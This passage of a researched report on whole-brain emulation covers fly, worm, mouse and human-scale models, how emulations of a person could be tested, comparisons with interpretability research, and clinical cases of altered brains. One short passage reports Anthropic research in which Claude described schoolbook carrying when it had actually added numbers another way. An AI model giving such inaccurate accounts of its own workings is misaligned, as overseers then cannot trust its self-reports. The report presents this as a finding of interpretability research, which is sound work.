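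Eon's technical account gives no accuracy figure for the embodied fly. News coverage has instead used figures from the 2024 paper, whose model had no body and no behaviour. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an investor's blog post, credits the embodied fly with "91% behavior accuracy", but 91 per cent is the share of the 2024 model's 164 checked predictions that were right. Nearly all of those predictions were about which neurons respond to a taste or a touch, or what happens when researchers switch a type of neuron on or off. Futurism wrote that the earlier model had predicted the "motor behavior of the simulated fly" with 95 per cent accuracy, which appears to be the score from the experiment on 106 types of neuron.

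The embodied fly adds very little to the evidence that a copied brain behaves like the original, because the parts that make it look alive learned to mimic the movements of real flies. The earlier work without a body is more convincing, because the wiring had to be right for the model to work. Later versions may be able to copy more of the walking, because researchers have now mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord together.

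### Fish, mice and people

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's. The largest piece of rodent brain imaged in enough detail to trace the wiring is about a cubic millimetre, so anyone who models a whole mouse brain today must make up most of its connections.

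Zebrafish larvae are a more realistic next step. They have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so microscopes can record 70 to 80 per cent of the neurons at once, though only about once a second. In 2025 Lueckmann and colleagues released a benchmark for testing how well programs forecast the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. Other researchers are still tracing that fish's wiring. When they finish, modellers will be able to check predictions based on the wiring against the same fish's activity. The worm and fly studies compared a connectome from one or a few animals with experiments on others, so they could at best show that a model resembled a typical worm or fly.

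For mice, the most accurate models are trained on recorded brain activity and don't copy any wiring. In 2025 Wang and colleagues recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were watching videos, and trained an artificial network to predict the activity from what the mouse saw and how it moved. The network could predict responses to new videos and to kinds of image that were not in its training data, such as moving dots. It needed only a little extra data to work for a new mouse. This is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and it covers a small part of the brain. But its tests on unfamiliar images are a good example of how to test emulations, because owners will want to use emulations in situations that nobody recorded.

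The largest human model, which Jianfeng Feng and his colleagues at Fudan University published in 2024, has 86 billion simulated neurons, as many as a human brain. The team took the density of neurons in each region and the broad pattern of connections between regions from scans of Feng's own brain. The scans could not show individual connections, so the team generated them. Schons reports that the model ran on 14,012 graphics processors and needed about 10 hours to simulate 5 minutes.

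The team checked the model by converting its spikes into the signal an fMRI scanner would have recorded and comparing this with Feng's real scans. Schons calls the correlation moderate and finds that unsurprising, given how large the model is and how little test data there was. The team had also used Feng's scans to adjust the model, so some of the agreement shows only that the adjustment worked. The model has about as many neurons as a human brain, but nothing in it corresponds to anything Feng remembers.

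The digital twin that Stanford announced in November 2026, as The Transmitter reported, will also rely on scans of living people. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the team will combine fMRI, which locates activity to within about a millimetre, with magnetic sensors that track it millisecond by millisecond. They hope that a model that matches both kinds of recording and the person's behaviour will reveal activity in finer detail than the scanners can, comparable to the detail recorded by electrodes inside the brain. They plan to test the model on conditions left out of its training and on other laboratories' data, and to compare it with simpler models.

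| Model | What the builders copied | What they guessed, tuned or left out | What they compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm connectome model (2023) | Wiring | Strength and timing of connections; no signalling outside synapses | Living worms' responses to stimulating single neurons | R² below 0 |
| BAAIWorm (2024) | Wiring and shapes of 136 neurons | Connection strengths, tuned to recordings | Those recordings, and real worms' paths to food | Similar zigzag path; few other behaviours |
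| Fly brain (2024) | Wiring of the whole brain | Identical, simplified neurons | 164 experimental results | 91% correct, or 84% without the largest experiment |
| Fly motion vision (2024) | Wiring of 64 cell types | Other cell properties, trained on a motion task | Recordings from 26 studies | Broad agreement |
| Embodied fly (2026) | The 2024 fly brain | Hand-set links to the body; ready-trained walking | Nothing published | No score |
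| Mouse visual cortex (2025) | No wiring | Everything, trained on recordings | Responses to new videos and new kinds of image | Accurate for both |
| Human-scale model (2024) | Regional densities and connections from one person's scans | Individual connections | The same person's fMRI | Moderate correlation |

### Different circuits with the same activity

Stanford's hope depends on how many different circuits could produce the same scans. Experiments on a very small circuit suggest the number could be large.

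In lobsters and crabs, a group of neurons drives the stomach muscles in a steady rhythm, with three kinds of cell firing in turn. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of this circuit. All had the same layout, but the strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells varied. More than 450,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range that the researchers had measured in real lobsters, though some of these had very different connection strengths and cell properties. Someone who adjusted a model until its rhythm looked right could end up with any of these versions.

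Differences like these can stay hidden until something disturbs the circuit. In 2010 Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues warmed the circuit in crabs from 7 to 23 degrees Celsius, roughly the range the animals experience in the sea. The rhythm became about four times as fast, but the cells still fired in the same order and with the same relative timing. When the researchers warmed the circuit further in later experiments, the rhythm broke down in different ways in different crabs, even though their rhythms had looked alike at lower temperatures.

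This is a problem for anyone who wants to test an emulation by watching how it behaves in ordinary situations. A scan would supply the wiring of a person's brain, but the builders would have to estimate the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells, which Prinz and her colleagues varied. The friend's emulation might say what she would have said in a hundred quiet conversations and still panic during an argument in which she would have stayed calm. People already predict one another worst in unfamiliar situations, and with an emulation they would also have to allow for errors in the copy that appear there.

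The crabs are also somewhat reassuring, because they were all normal crabs. If an emulation reacted to stress as some other person would, it might be a bad copy of the friend, but strangers would have no trouble understanding it as a human being. Those who had known her well would be most likely to misjudge it, because they would expect her reaction.

More data can also rule out some candidate models. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their fly network with the same wiring. These fell into groups that made different predictions about how certain cells respond to motion, so a recording from one of those cells would rule out some of the groups. Builders of a human emulation could likewise look for where candidate models' predictions differ and choose tests that would distinguish between them.

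### Connections that never change

Most of these models keep every connection at a fixed strength. Eon Systems lists learning, hunger and hormonal changes among the things largely missing from its simulated fly. A real fly that has eaten enough loses interest in sugar. The brain model doesn't track whether the simulated fly has eaten, so the fly keeps responding to sugar in the same way however much it has had.

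A human emulation with fixed connections would keep whatever the original had learned before the scan. It might also hold a telephone number in mind for a few seconds, since ongoing activity can store information briefly without lasting changes in the synapses. But if the friend's emulation heard that her father had recovered, it might react just as she would have, and then a few minutes later explain that it couldn't take a job in another city because he was ill. Anyone who talked to it briefly would understand it well, but over an afternoon they would find that it could no longer keep track of events in its own life.

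Builders could let the connections change, but they could learn little from a scan about the rules this requires, and small errors in those rules can add up quickly. To take an invented figure, if a wrong rule made a connection grow by an extra 0.1 per cent every minute, the connection would be about four times too strong after one day (1.001 to the power of 1,440 is 4.2). Living brains have mechanisms that weaken connections when they grow too strong, which would limit the error if builders copied them correctly.

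The comparisons so far are too short to show how fast a copy would drift from its original. Randi and colleagues followed each response for 30 seconds, and the human-scale model covered five minutes of brain activity. None of these studies compared a model with an animal after both had learned something.

### Whether a preserved brain contains enough

An emulation made from a dead brain can work only if the preserved structure contains the necessary information, or if researchers can supply what is missing from studies of other brains. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this and published the results in 2025. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The respondents did not agree on which physical details matter, or how small those details are.

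The researchers also asked how likely it was that someone could, in theory, make a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. The median answer was about 40 per cent. This is consistent with the first result, since someone can believe that synapses store memories and still doubt that a scan would reveal everything needed to emulate the brain. Individual answers varied widely, so the median does not represent a consensus.

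The median respondent expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, is close to the survey's date for a worm. Neuroscientists have no special record of forecasting technology, and AI may speed up the work in ways that few of them considered. Their doubts about structure deserve more weight than their dates, because structure is something they study and the results from the worm give those doubts some support.

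### Checking an emulation of a person

After the announcement about the fly, Carboncopies called for the field to agree on definitions of success and ways to measure it. Eon Systems says it is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is. Zanichelli and colleagues chose not to cover personality preservation in their report, the most thorough account of the field, so it includes no test of whether an emulation is like a particular person.

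Under a proposed "embodied Turing test", a model would pass if observers could not tell its behaviour from a recording of the real animal. Schons says the two are trivial to tell apart for every current model. Even a pass would prove little about the brain, because the worm's connectome can make a fly's body walk. Testers would need to repeat the test with the emulation's connections shuffled. If the shuffled version also passed, the lifelike behaviour must have come from something other than the arrangement of the connections.

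Scanning a person's brain destroys it, so testers would have to collect her answers beforehand. They could ask her several hundred questions, ask them again two weeks later, and keep both sets of answers from the builders. The second set would show how consistent she is, since people do not always answer the same question the same way. To use invented figures again, if she repeats 80 per cent of her own answers and the emulation matches 72 per cent, it has done nine-tenths as well as she did. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard is that the model's errors should be no larger than the brain's own noise, and this test applies it to behaviour that anyone can observe.

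A test of opinions cannot distinguish an emulated brain from a well-informed imitation. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions on their behalf. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own when they answered the same questions again two weeks later, although it did not emulate their brains.

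Private memories could distinguish an emulation from an imitation like the language model trained on a diary, because the imitation would have to guess them. Before the scan, the friend could write down things she has never told anyone or recorded elsewhere, such as where she once hid a birthday present, and seal them in an envelope. If the emulation got most of them right, that would also show that it was a copy of her and not of people in general. It might still have her memories but the wrong temperament, so testers would have to check the two separately.

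They would also need to disturb it. Modellers of the worm have begun to do this. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, describes stimulating simulated neurons one at a time and comparing the responses with those that Randi and colleagues measured. Doctors can't do this throughout a living human brain. By Schons's figures, one of the most advanced implants records between 300 and 1,200 neurons, at best about one in 70 million of the brain's neurons. But testers could record how the friend behaves when she is short of sleep, slightly drunk, in pain or under pressure, and then recreate those conditions for the emulation. If the builders had chosen the wrong circuit from the many that fit her ordinary behaviour, these tests would be more likely to expose the mistake.

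Most of the confidence in a method of emulating human brains would have to come from tests on animals. Researchers could train a hundred mice, each to expect food in a different place, scan their brains, and ask a second team to predict from the emulations alone what each mouse had learned. If the method worked on mice that nobody had used to develop it, researchers would have some reason to trust it with a person, though tests on mice couldn't show whether it preserves a sense of humour or a grudge.

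All these tests compare the emulation with something the original person did. If its owners ran it at a hundred times normal speed, or set it to work alongside fifty copies of itself, they would have no record of her in that position to compare it with, and they could not predict its behavior even from a perfect score on every earlier test.

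## Whether a complete record of a brain explains how it works

An emulation could pass every test of faithfulness and still be as hard to explain as the brain it came from. Its owners could look up the state of any neuron at any moment without understanding how its neurons produce its decisions. Nobody has such a record of a human brain, but researchers have complete records of a computer chip and of artificial neural networks, and they have tried to explain both.

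### Copying without explaining

Sandberg and Bostrom take understanding a brain model to mean having a compressed mental picture of its important features. They think an emulation can succeed without anyone having such a picture. Their example is brain rhythms, which may help bind separate features into one concept. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons, an accurate model of the neurons will produce them, even if its builders don't know what the rhythms do.

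How much the builders must understand depends on the level of detail they choose. A coarse model might replace a whole brain area with a program that does the same job. This would need relatively little computing power, but the builders would have to know what that area does. A model of every neuron needs far more computing power but only general knowledge of how neurons behave. If emulation needs at least that much detail, the first emulations will probably be built by people who know a lot about neurons and much less about what the neurons do together.

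### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete data would be enough to explain how a system works by studying one that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. From this wiring diagram, the equivalent of a brain's connectome, the team emulated the chip accurately enough to run the original games.

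Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them. It ran ten seconds of each one starting up and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, which the researchers analysed with standard methods from neuroscience.

The researchers could judge the results because engineering students learn how a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. A circuit called an adder does the sum. It consists of simple logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A good method should have led the researchers towards some of this explanation.

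Neuroscientists often try to learn what a brain area does by disabling it and seeing what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture. About 1,560 of the transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many were necessary for none. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. No transistor is specialised for a particular game. Each one does a small step, such as part of an addition, that a game may or may not need. A researcher who got the same results from brain cells might wrongly conclude that some of the cells were specialised for one game, such as Donkey Kong.

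Another common method is to measure a neuron's "tuning curve", which is how its activity changes with some feature of the world. Some of the chip's transistors switched on much more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness. The researchers knew that none of the five they picked out had a direct role in setting the brightness. The transistors' activity was probably related to brightness because both the activity and the picture differed between stages of the game.

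The other methods also produced results that looked meaningful:

| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors into types by their connections | Several types, some with a recognisable job, such as storing a value | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing the activity of pairs of transistors | Very weak correlations, as if each worked independently | Assuming independence gave badly wrong predictions for larger groups |
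| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms much like a brain's, which differed between regions | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some true links, such as from the registers to the accumulator, another small store | It missed the link back to the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently |
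| Reducing all the activity to six underlying patterns | Patterns that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | True, but little help in explaining how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording found these results surprisingly similar to published results about real brains. That should worry neuroscientists, who have no circuit diagram of the brain they could use to check which of their own findings are misleading in the same way.

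Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is not much like a brain. Brains are noisy, they evolved, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. The researchers reply that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to explain, since it is small, has one kind of part and does nothing at random. This is a good reply about complexity, but it doesn't address robustness. Brains usually keep working when a few neurons die, whereas a single bad transistor can stop a chip. So when damage to a brain area removes only one ability, this is probably better evidence of what the area does than a crashed game is of what a transistor does.

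The experiment was also narrow. The researchers recorded only the start of three games, and each game used many of the chip's functions at once. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been running a program that did only one kind of sum. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches they were using. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes testing the same methods on artificial networks, which are somewhat closer to brains.

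### What would count as an explanation

Jonas and Kording mention two practical tests of understanding. Someone who understands a system should be able to repair it, and someone who understands a part should be able to build a replacement for it. Swapping in a spare copy would not count, because that takes no knowledge of what the part does. An emulation's makers could therefore have a perfect backup of every circuit and still fail the second test.

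Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, add that an explanation must be short enough for someone to grasp. A programmer can write a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. The trained network stores what it has learned in millions of connection strengths. Anyone can inspect these numbers, but Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

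Some skills can be described briefly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go perfectly, and however many rules a player learns, the ones left out still matter. Lillicrap and Kording expect most human abilities to be more like Go because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and they know similar facts about tens of thousands of other kinds of object.

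Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, like the temperature and pressure that let physicists predict how a gas behaves without following every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for complicated abilities. It works for a gas because the atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, whereas each neuron may be unique and its connections may depend on something that happened decades ago.

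They therefore recommend that neuroscientists study how brains develop and learn, since the rules for this may be much simpler than the results. Knowing these rules would help people predict how the emulation would change with experience, but it would not explain why the emulation turned down a job. That decision depends on what the friend had learned about her father, her last employer and herself.

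But explaining one decision may be much easier than explaining a whole brain. Perhaps no short description could cover everything the friend knows, but her refusal might depend mainly on one memory and one fear. If researchers found the circuits behind the memory and the fear, and showed that weakening either circuit changed her answer, they would have a fairly good explanation of the refusal.

A large network can also behave more simply than its size suggests. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a network of 5,000 simulated neurons whose connections allowed its activity to vary in only six independent ways. That network was linear, meaning its response to combined inputs was the sum of its responses to each one, and brains are more complicated. Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that real brains might have features, such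 as separate modules, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks.

### Experiments that only an emulation would allow

An emulation's owners could do experiments that are impossible on a living brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, point out that people could record an uploaded brain's activity in as much detail as they liked and alter any part of the brain instantly, without surgery. They could also try a change on a copy and restore the copy if the change went badly.

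Being able to rerun a decision may be the most useful of these freedoms. Nobody can offer the friend the same job twice and get two independent answers, because the second time she remembers the first. Researchers could save her emulation's state just before the offer and run it from there a thousand times, with different random noise each time. If it refused in, say, 90 per cent of ordinary runs but only 30 per cent of runs with a certain group of neurons silenced, they would have good evidence that the group contributed to the refusal.

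A single pair of runs would be much weaker evidence. If the brain's dynamics are chaotic, almost any small change could alter a close decision. Strengthening one synapse might turn a refusal into an acceptance even if that synapse had no particular connection to jobs or fathers. The researchers would need to show that the change shifted her answers over many runs, and ideally that it didn't affect unrelated decisions.

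Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he argues that several things make this work easier than neuroscience. He can record every artificial neuron's response to millions of images, read the strength of every connection, and switch neurons off or edit them. Researchers at different institutions can study the same network and build on each other's results, whereas a laboratory animal eventually dies. Researchers studying an emulation would have all of these advantages too.

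Olah can also start with an image of random noise and adjust it until an artificial neuron responds as strongly as possible, which helps show what the neuron detects. If the result is a complete dog's head, the neuron is responding to more than ears. Neuroscientists have tried something similar using an artificial network as a stand-in for a real neuron, but Olah worries that the image may contain things that excite only the stand-in. With an emulation, researchers could in principle adjust the image for the copied neuron directly, though the copy itself might be inaccurate.

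People studying an emulation would lack one of Olah's advantages. Image-recognition networks often contain thousands of copies of the same neuron, each responding to a different part of the picture. By Olah's count, early vision in one well-known network has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough to study one at a time. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, and an emulation would have to include them all.

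The number of neurons would limit the other experiments too. If researchers silenced each of a human emulation's 86 billion neurons in turn and watched one minute of behaviour each time, the runs would take about 160,000 years at normal speed. They could run many copies at once, but silencing just one neuron would probably make no noticeable difference in most cases, and there are nearly 4 billion trillion pairs to try. The researchers would need a good idea of what to look for, just as Jonas and Kording would have needed to know about adders.

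Sotala and Yampolskiy also note that human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, so even researchers who were free to change an emulation might struggle to find changes that greatly improved it. Olah is glad that his work doesn't require him to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of an experiment, but researchers who ran the friend's emulation through a thousand job offers might have to consider whether the emulation minded.

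### What models of animals have explained

Modellers already do some of this with small circuits. *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator*, from 2018, describes a search for simulated circuits that could produce the rhythm of a crawling worm. The search found many, and the researchers checked which connections each one needed. Two kinds of connection were never necessary, and another was unnecessary in 99 per cent of the working circuits.

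This left a much smaller circuit, which the researchers looked for in the worm's actual wiring. In the hermaphrodite, they found all the key parts of one version of the circuit together in three places. This is a modest explanation of the rhythm. It gives a short list of parts that could produce the rhythm and places in the animal to test that possibility, but the living worm may produce its rhythm some other way.

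The whole-brain fly model has also helped researchers work out what particular taste neurons do. But *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, calls a model of this kind a twin of the wiring, not of the living brain. It considers such models suitable for predicting what groups of neurons do, but not what single cells do. Researchers who rerun the fly model repeatedly will therefore learn exactly how the model works, but must still find out how much of this is true of flies.

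A model that didn't copy the wiring of a mouse's brain has helped to explain that wiring. In 2025 Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used an artificial neural network trained on recordings from mouse visual cortex to estimate which visual features each neuron responds to, and where in the animal's view. They compared these estimates with a map of the neurons' connections. Neurons that preferred similar features were more likely to connect than their closeness in the brain would predict, but responding to the same part of the view made no such difference. People can remember and use this rule, though it doesn't explain how a mouse recognises anything.

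The network that made those estimates is also hard to explain. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that the models that predict best may give less understanding, according to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2020). A perfect emulation would be an extreme case, because it would predict the brain better than any other model but be no simpler than the brain. Scientists would therefore still need to build simpler models of the emulation.

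*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) gives a reason to expect that brains have simpler descriptions. Firing uses energy, and a neuron cannot fire at a rate below zero. Suppose two neurons have to represent two unrelated things, such as an object's colour and its position. Under these conditions, they usually use less energy if one responds to colour and the other to position than if each responds to a mixture of the two. A researcher who records from either neuron then has a good chance of seeing what it represents.

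They also show that single neurons can reveal which method a network is using. In their example, a small network has to sort four points into two classes. Each point's first two coordinates are 1 or −1, and its class depends on whether they match. The third coordinate is Δ for one class and −Δ for the other, so it also identifies the class, but the difference is slight if Δ is small. The network can use two neurons to read the third coordinate, or four neurons, one for each point.

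Whittington and Dorrell measure the cost of each method by adding up the squares of all the connection strengths. At best, the two methods cost

two neurons: 4/Δ,  four neurons: 8/√(2 + Δ²)

The two methods are equally efficient when Δ is √(2/3), or about 0.82. If Δ is smaller, using four neurons is more efficient, because two would need very strong connections to pick up such a faint clue. If Δ is larger, using two is more efficient. Researchers can then tell which method the network uses just by looking at what the individual neurons respond to.

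If brains work like this, a neuron's tuning curve may be more informative than a transistor's. Whittington and Dorrell mention several discoveries that began with single neurons, including the finding that dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward. But they say their thesis is far from substantiated. Most of their examples come from areas involved in memory and planning, and they say vision needs much more work because nobody knows what method the brain uses for it.

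### The comparison with language models

An emulation would be a program, like a language model, and its owners could read every number in it. Some people who doubt the value of emulations argue that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, but if they mean access, they are mistaken. The methods for studying artificial networks and brains also overlap. Mineault and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers have measured tuning curves and searched for the images that most excite a neuron, much as neuroscientists did before them.

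The argument is stronger if it is about what researchers have learned so far, because thousands of people can now study language models and nobody has a human emulation to study. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern of activity in its model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the company released a version with that pattern turned up, it steered every conversation back to the bridge. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a conference at which Olah spoke, also describes newer work in which Anthropic researchers found patterns for emotion concepts such as calm, anger and loneliness, and could change the model's behaviour by turning them up or down.

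Those patterns reflected whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, and the researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model. It would be easy, but wrong, to conclude from the pattern for calm that the model was in a calm mood. A person's mood can last all afternoon and affect what she does, and so could a faithful emulation's. Researchers might therefore find an emulation's emotions easier to interpret, because they already know roughly how moods work.

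Explaining how a language model reaches an answer is harder than finding a concept in it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which Claude answered particular prompts. They found, for example, that it added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

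*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes interpretability as a field with many intriguing results but little agreement on an overall framework. This is despite the fact that developers can record a language model's whole training and repeat it with something changed. To find out whether a habit came from certain documents, they can train another model without those documents. Researchers studying an emulation couldn't do this, because the emulated person's upbringing happened once and nobody kept a full record of it.

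Progress on language models may not carry over to emulations. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Individual neurons in a language model often respond to a mixture of unrelated things. If Whittington and Dorrell are right, this is less common in brains. Researchers would also have some idea of where to look in an emulation, since they know, for instance, that the hippocampus is important for memory. But Jonas and Kording warn that specialists still disagree about how to divide the brain into areas, and mostly don't know how each area's output depends on its input.

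When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added the two numbers, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. Like the shoppers explaining their choice of stockings, it gave a plausible account that didn't match what had happened inside it. The friend's emulation might do the same if asked why it had refused the job, but its owners could check its answer. If it said it had refused for its father's sake, they could change what it believed about his health, rerun the offer, and see whether it still refused.

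## Observations of people whose brains or surroundings have changed

An early emulation would probably contain errors, and it might have no proper body. Nobody has such an emulation to examine, but illness, surgery and confinement have changed people's brains and surroundings in at least roughly similar ways. Doctors and psychologists have recorded what happened to these people, and sometimes whether others could still make sense of them.

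### Drugs that change what someone wants

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that release dopamine. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and some start to gamble compulsively. In 2005 Leann Dodd and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described 11 such patients. Seven had begun gambling within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose.

In a study published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues measured how common such problems are by interviewing 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada about gambling, shopping, sex and binge eating. Of the patients taking an agonist, 17.1 per cent had a compulsive problem with at least one of these, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar difference among 470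 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 per cent compared with 6.9 per cent.

Weintraub's team interviewed each patient only once, so they couldn't show that the drug came before the problem. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* adds that a manufacturer supported the study and that 98.1 per cent of the patients were taking some dopamine drug, which left hardly anyone untreated for comparison. Later studies fill some of these gaps. The Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* reports impulse control problems in 12.7 per cent of 613 patients but only 1.6 per cent of 179 people without Parkinson's. According to MDedge, Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 French patients and found that about 45 per cent developed a problem within five years. The risk rose with the dose and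 the length of treatment, and the problems gradually went away after patients stopped the drug.

The drugs may act by distorting how people learn. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues had Parkinson's patients learn by trial and error which of two symbols was more often correct. Patients who had taken their medication learned more from being right than from being wrong, and patients who had not taken it did the reverse. If the drug makes people learn too little from losses, a gambler taking it has less reason to stop. He can seem normal over lunch and still lose his savings within a few months. His case is probably the closest human parallel to an emulation whose connections change by slightly wrong rules.

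His family can still predict much of what he does by everyday reasoning about what he wants and believes. For example, he hides the bank statements because he wants to gamble and believes his wife would stop him. But they can't work out why a man who never cared for casinos now wants to gamble, and they may blame his retirement or his marriage before anyone thinks of the tablets.

Most patients who take the drugs don't change like this. In the Spanish study, those who did were more likely to have been impulsive before they fell ill. The same chemical error could therefore be harmless in one person's emulation and ruinous in another's. So builders who had made one well-behaved emulation would not know whether their method was safe for the next person.

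### Antibodies against one type of receptor

NMDA receptors help synapses pass on signals and grow stronger. In a disease first identified in 2007, the immune system makes antibodies against these receptors. In *Anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis* (2008), Dalmau, Gleichman and colleagues described 100 patients, most of them young women. Seventy-seven saw a psychiatrist first, with symptoms such as paranoia, agitation and hallucinations. Most then became much sicker. Seventy-six had seizures, 88 became less responsive (often in a state resembling catatonia), and 66 could not breathe adequately on their own.

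To find out whether the antibodies were responsible, the researchers added patients' spinal fluid to rat neurons in a dish. Over several days the neurons lost many of their NMDA receptors but did not die. When the researchers switched to spinal fluid without the antibodies, the receptors returned. Most of the patients also recovered, 47 of them fully and 28 with mild lasting deficits. Another 18 had severe deficits, and 7 died.

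Two other findings suggest that losing the receptors causes the symptoms. The patients with the mildest illness had the lowest antibody levels. Dalmau, Lancaster and colleagues (2011) point out in *Clinical experience and laboratory investigations in patients with anti-NMDAR encephalitis* that ketamine, an anaesthetic that blocks the same receptor, produces a similar state, in which people may resist having their eyes opened but hardly react to pain.

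The 100 patients were not chosen at random, since doctors had sent many of them or their samples to a specialist centre. A later review, *Autoimmune encephalitis with psychiatric features in adults*, criticises the 2008 study for hardly describing the psychiatric symptoms, so the study gives little idea of how the patients seemed to people who knew them. The 2008 study does show that someone can become psychotic without any obvious damage to the brain's structure. MRI scans of 45 of the patients looked normal, and a brain that can recover so well has presumably kept most of its wiring.

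### Living with half a brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy by removing or disconnecting one of the brain's two hemispheres. The patients in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) had this operation at an average age of seven and were tested an average of five years later. Of the 53 with test results from before and after surgery, 34 changed by less than 15 IQ points, 11 declined by more, and eight improved by more.

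Many of the children scored low both times. The average IQ after surgery was 73 in children with Rasmussen syndrome, a progressive inflammation of one hemisphere, and 37 in those whose cortex had formed abnormally. The cause of the epilepsy predicted their abilities better than anything else. Parents reported few serious behaviour problems, though most of the children had limited social lives.

In *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (2021), Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues studied four adults who had had a hemispherectomy and had IQs in or near the normal range. All four described some social difficulties, such as having few friends or misreading body language. With the researchers, though, they showed "strikingly normal social behavior", making small talk and laughing at jokes, so a stranger would probably have understood them without effort.

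These four had done unusually well. *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026) reports IQs from 42 to 98 among 35 patients, and that sample excluded people who couldn't speak. Patients tended to rate their own everyday skills as above average, while people who knew them rated those skills as impaired. An emulation with missing parts might be equally unaware of what it had lost, so testers should question both the emulation and its friends.

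The operation is also a poor test of what happens when a healthy brain loses half its tissue, because the hemisphere that surgeons remove is usually working badly already and a child's brain has years to adapt. Adults can sometimes adapt too. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood*, describe a "high-functioning" man six years after a stroke led to the loss of most of one hemisphere, but he is a single case.

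A much smaller loss can do more harm, depending on where it is. In 1953 a surgeon removed a few cubic centimetres of tissue from the inner part of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes, and Molaison could form almost no new memories of events for the remaining 55 years of his life.

### Which modelling errors would matter

After a hemispherectomy, the remaining neurons still work normally, so they can take over some of what the lost neurons did. An antibody or a drug changes how neurons work wherever its receptor occurs, which leaves much less of the brain unaffected and able to compensate.

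Errors that many synapses share are more dangerous than independent errors, which mostly cancel. Suppose a simulated neuron adds up 1,000 equal inputs, and the builders' estimate of each one's strength is typically wrong by 20 per cent, some too high and others too low. If these errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by only about 0.6 per cent (20 divided by the square root of 1,000). But if every estimate is 20 per cent too high, so is the total.

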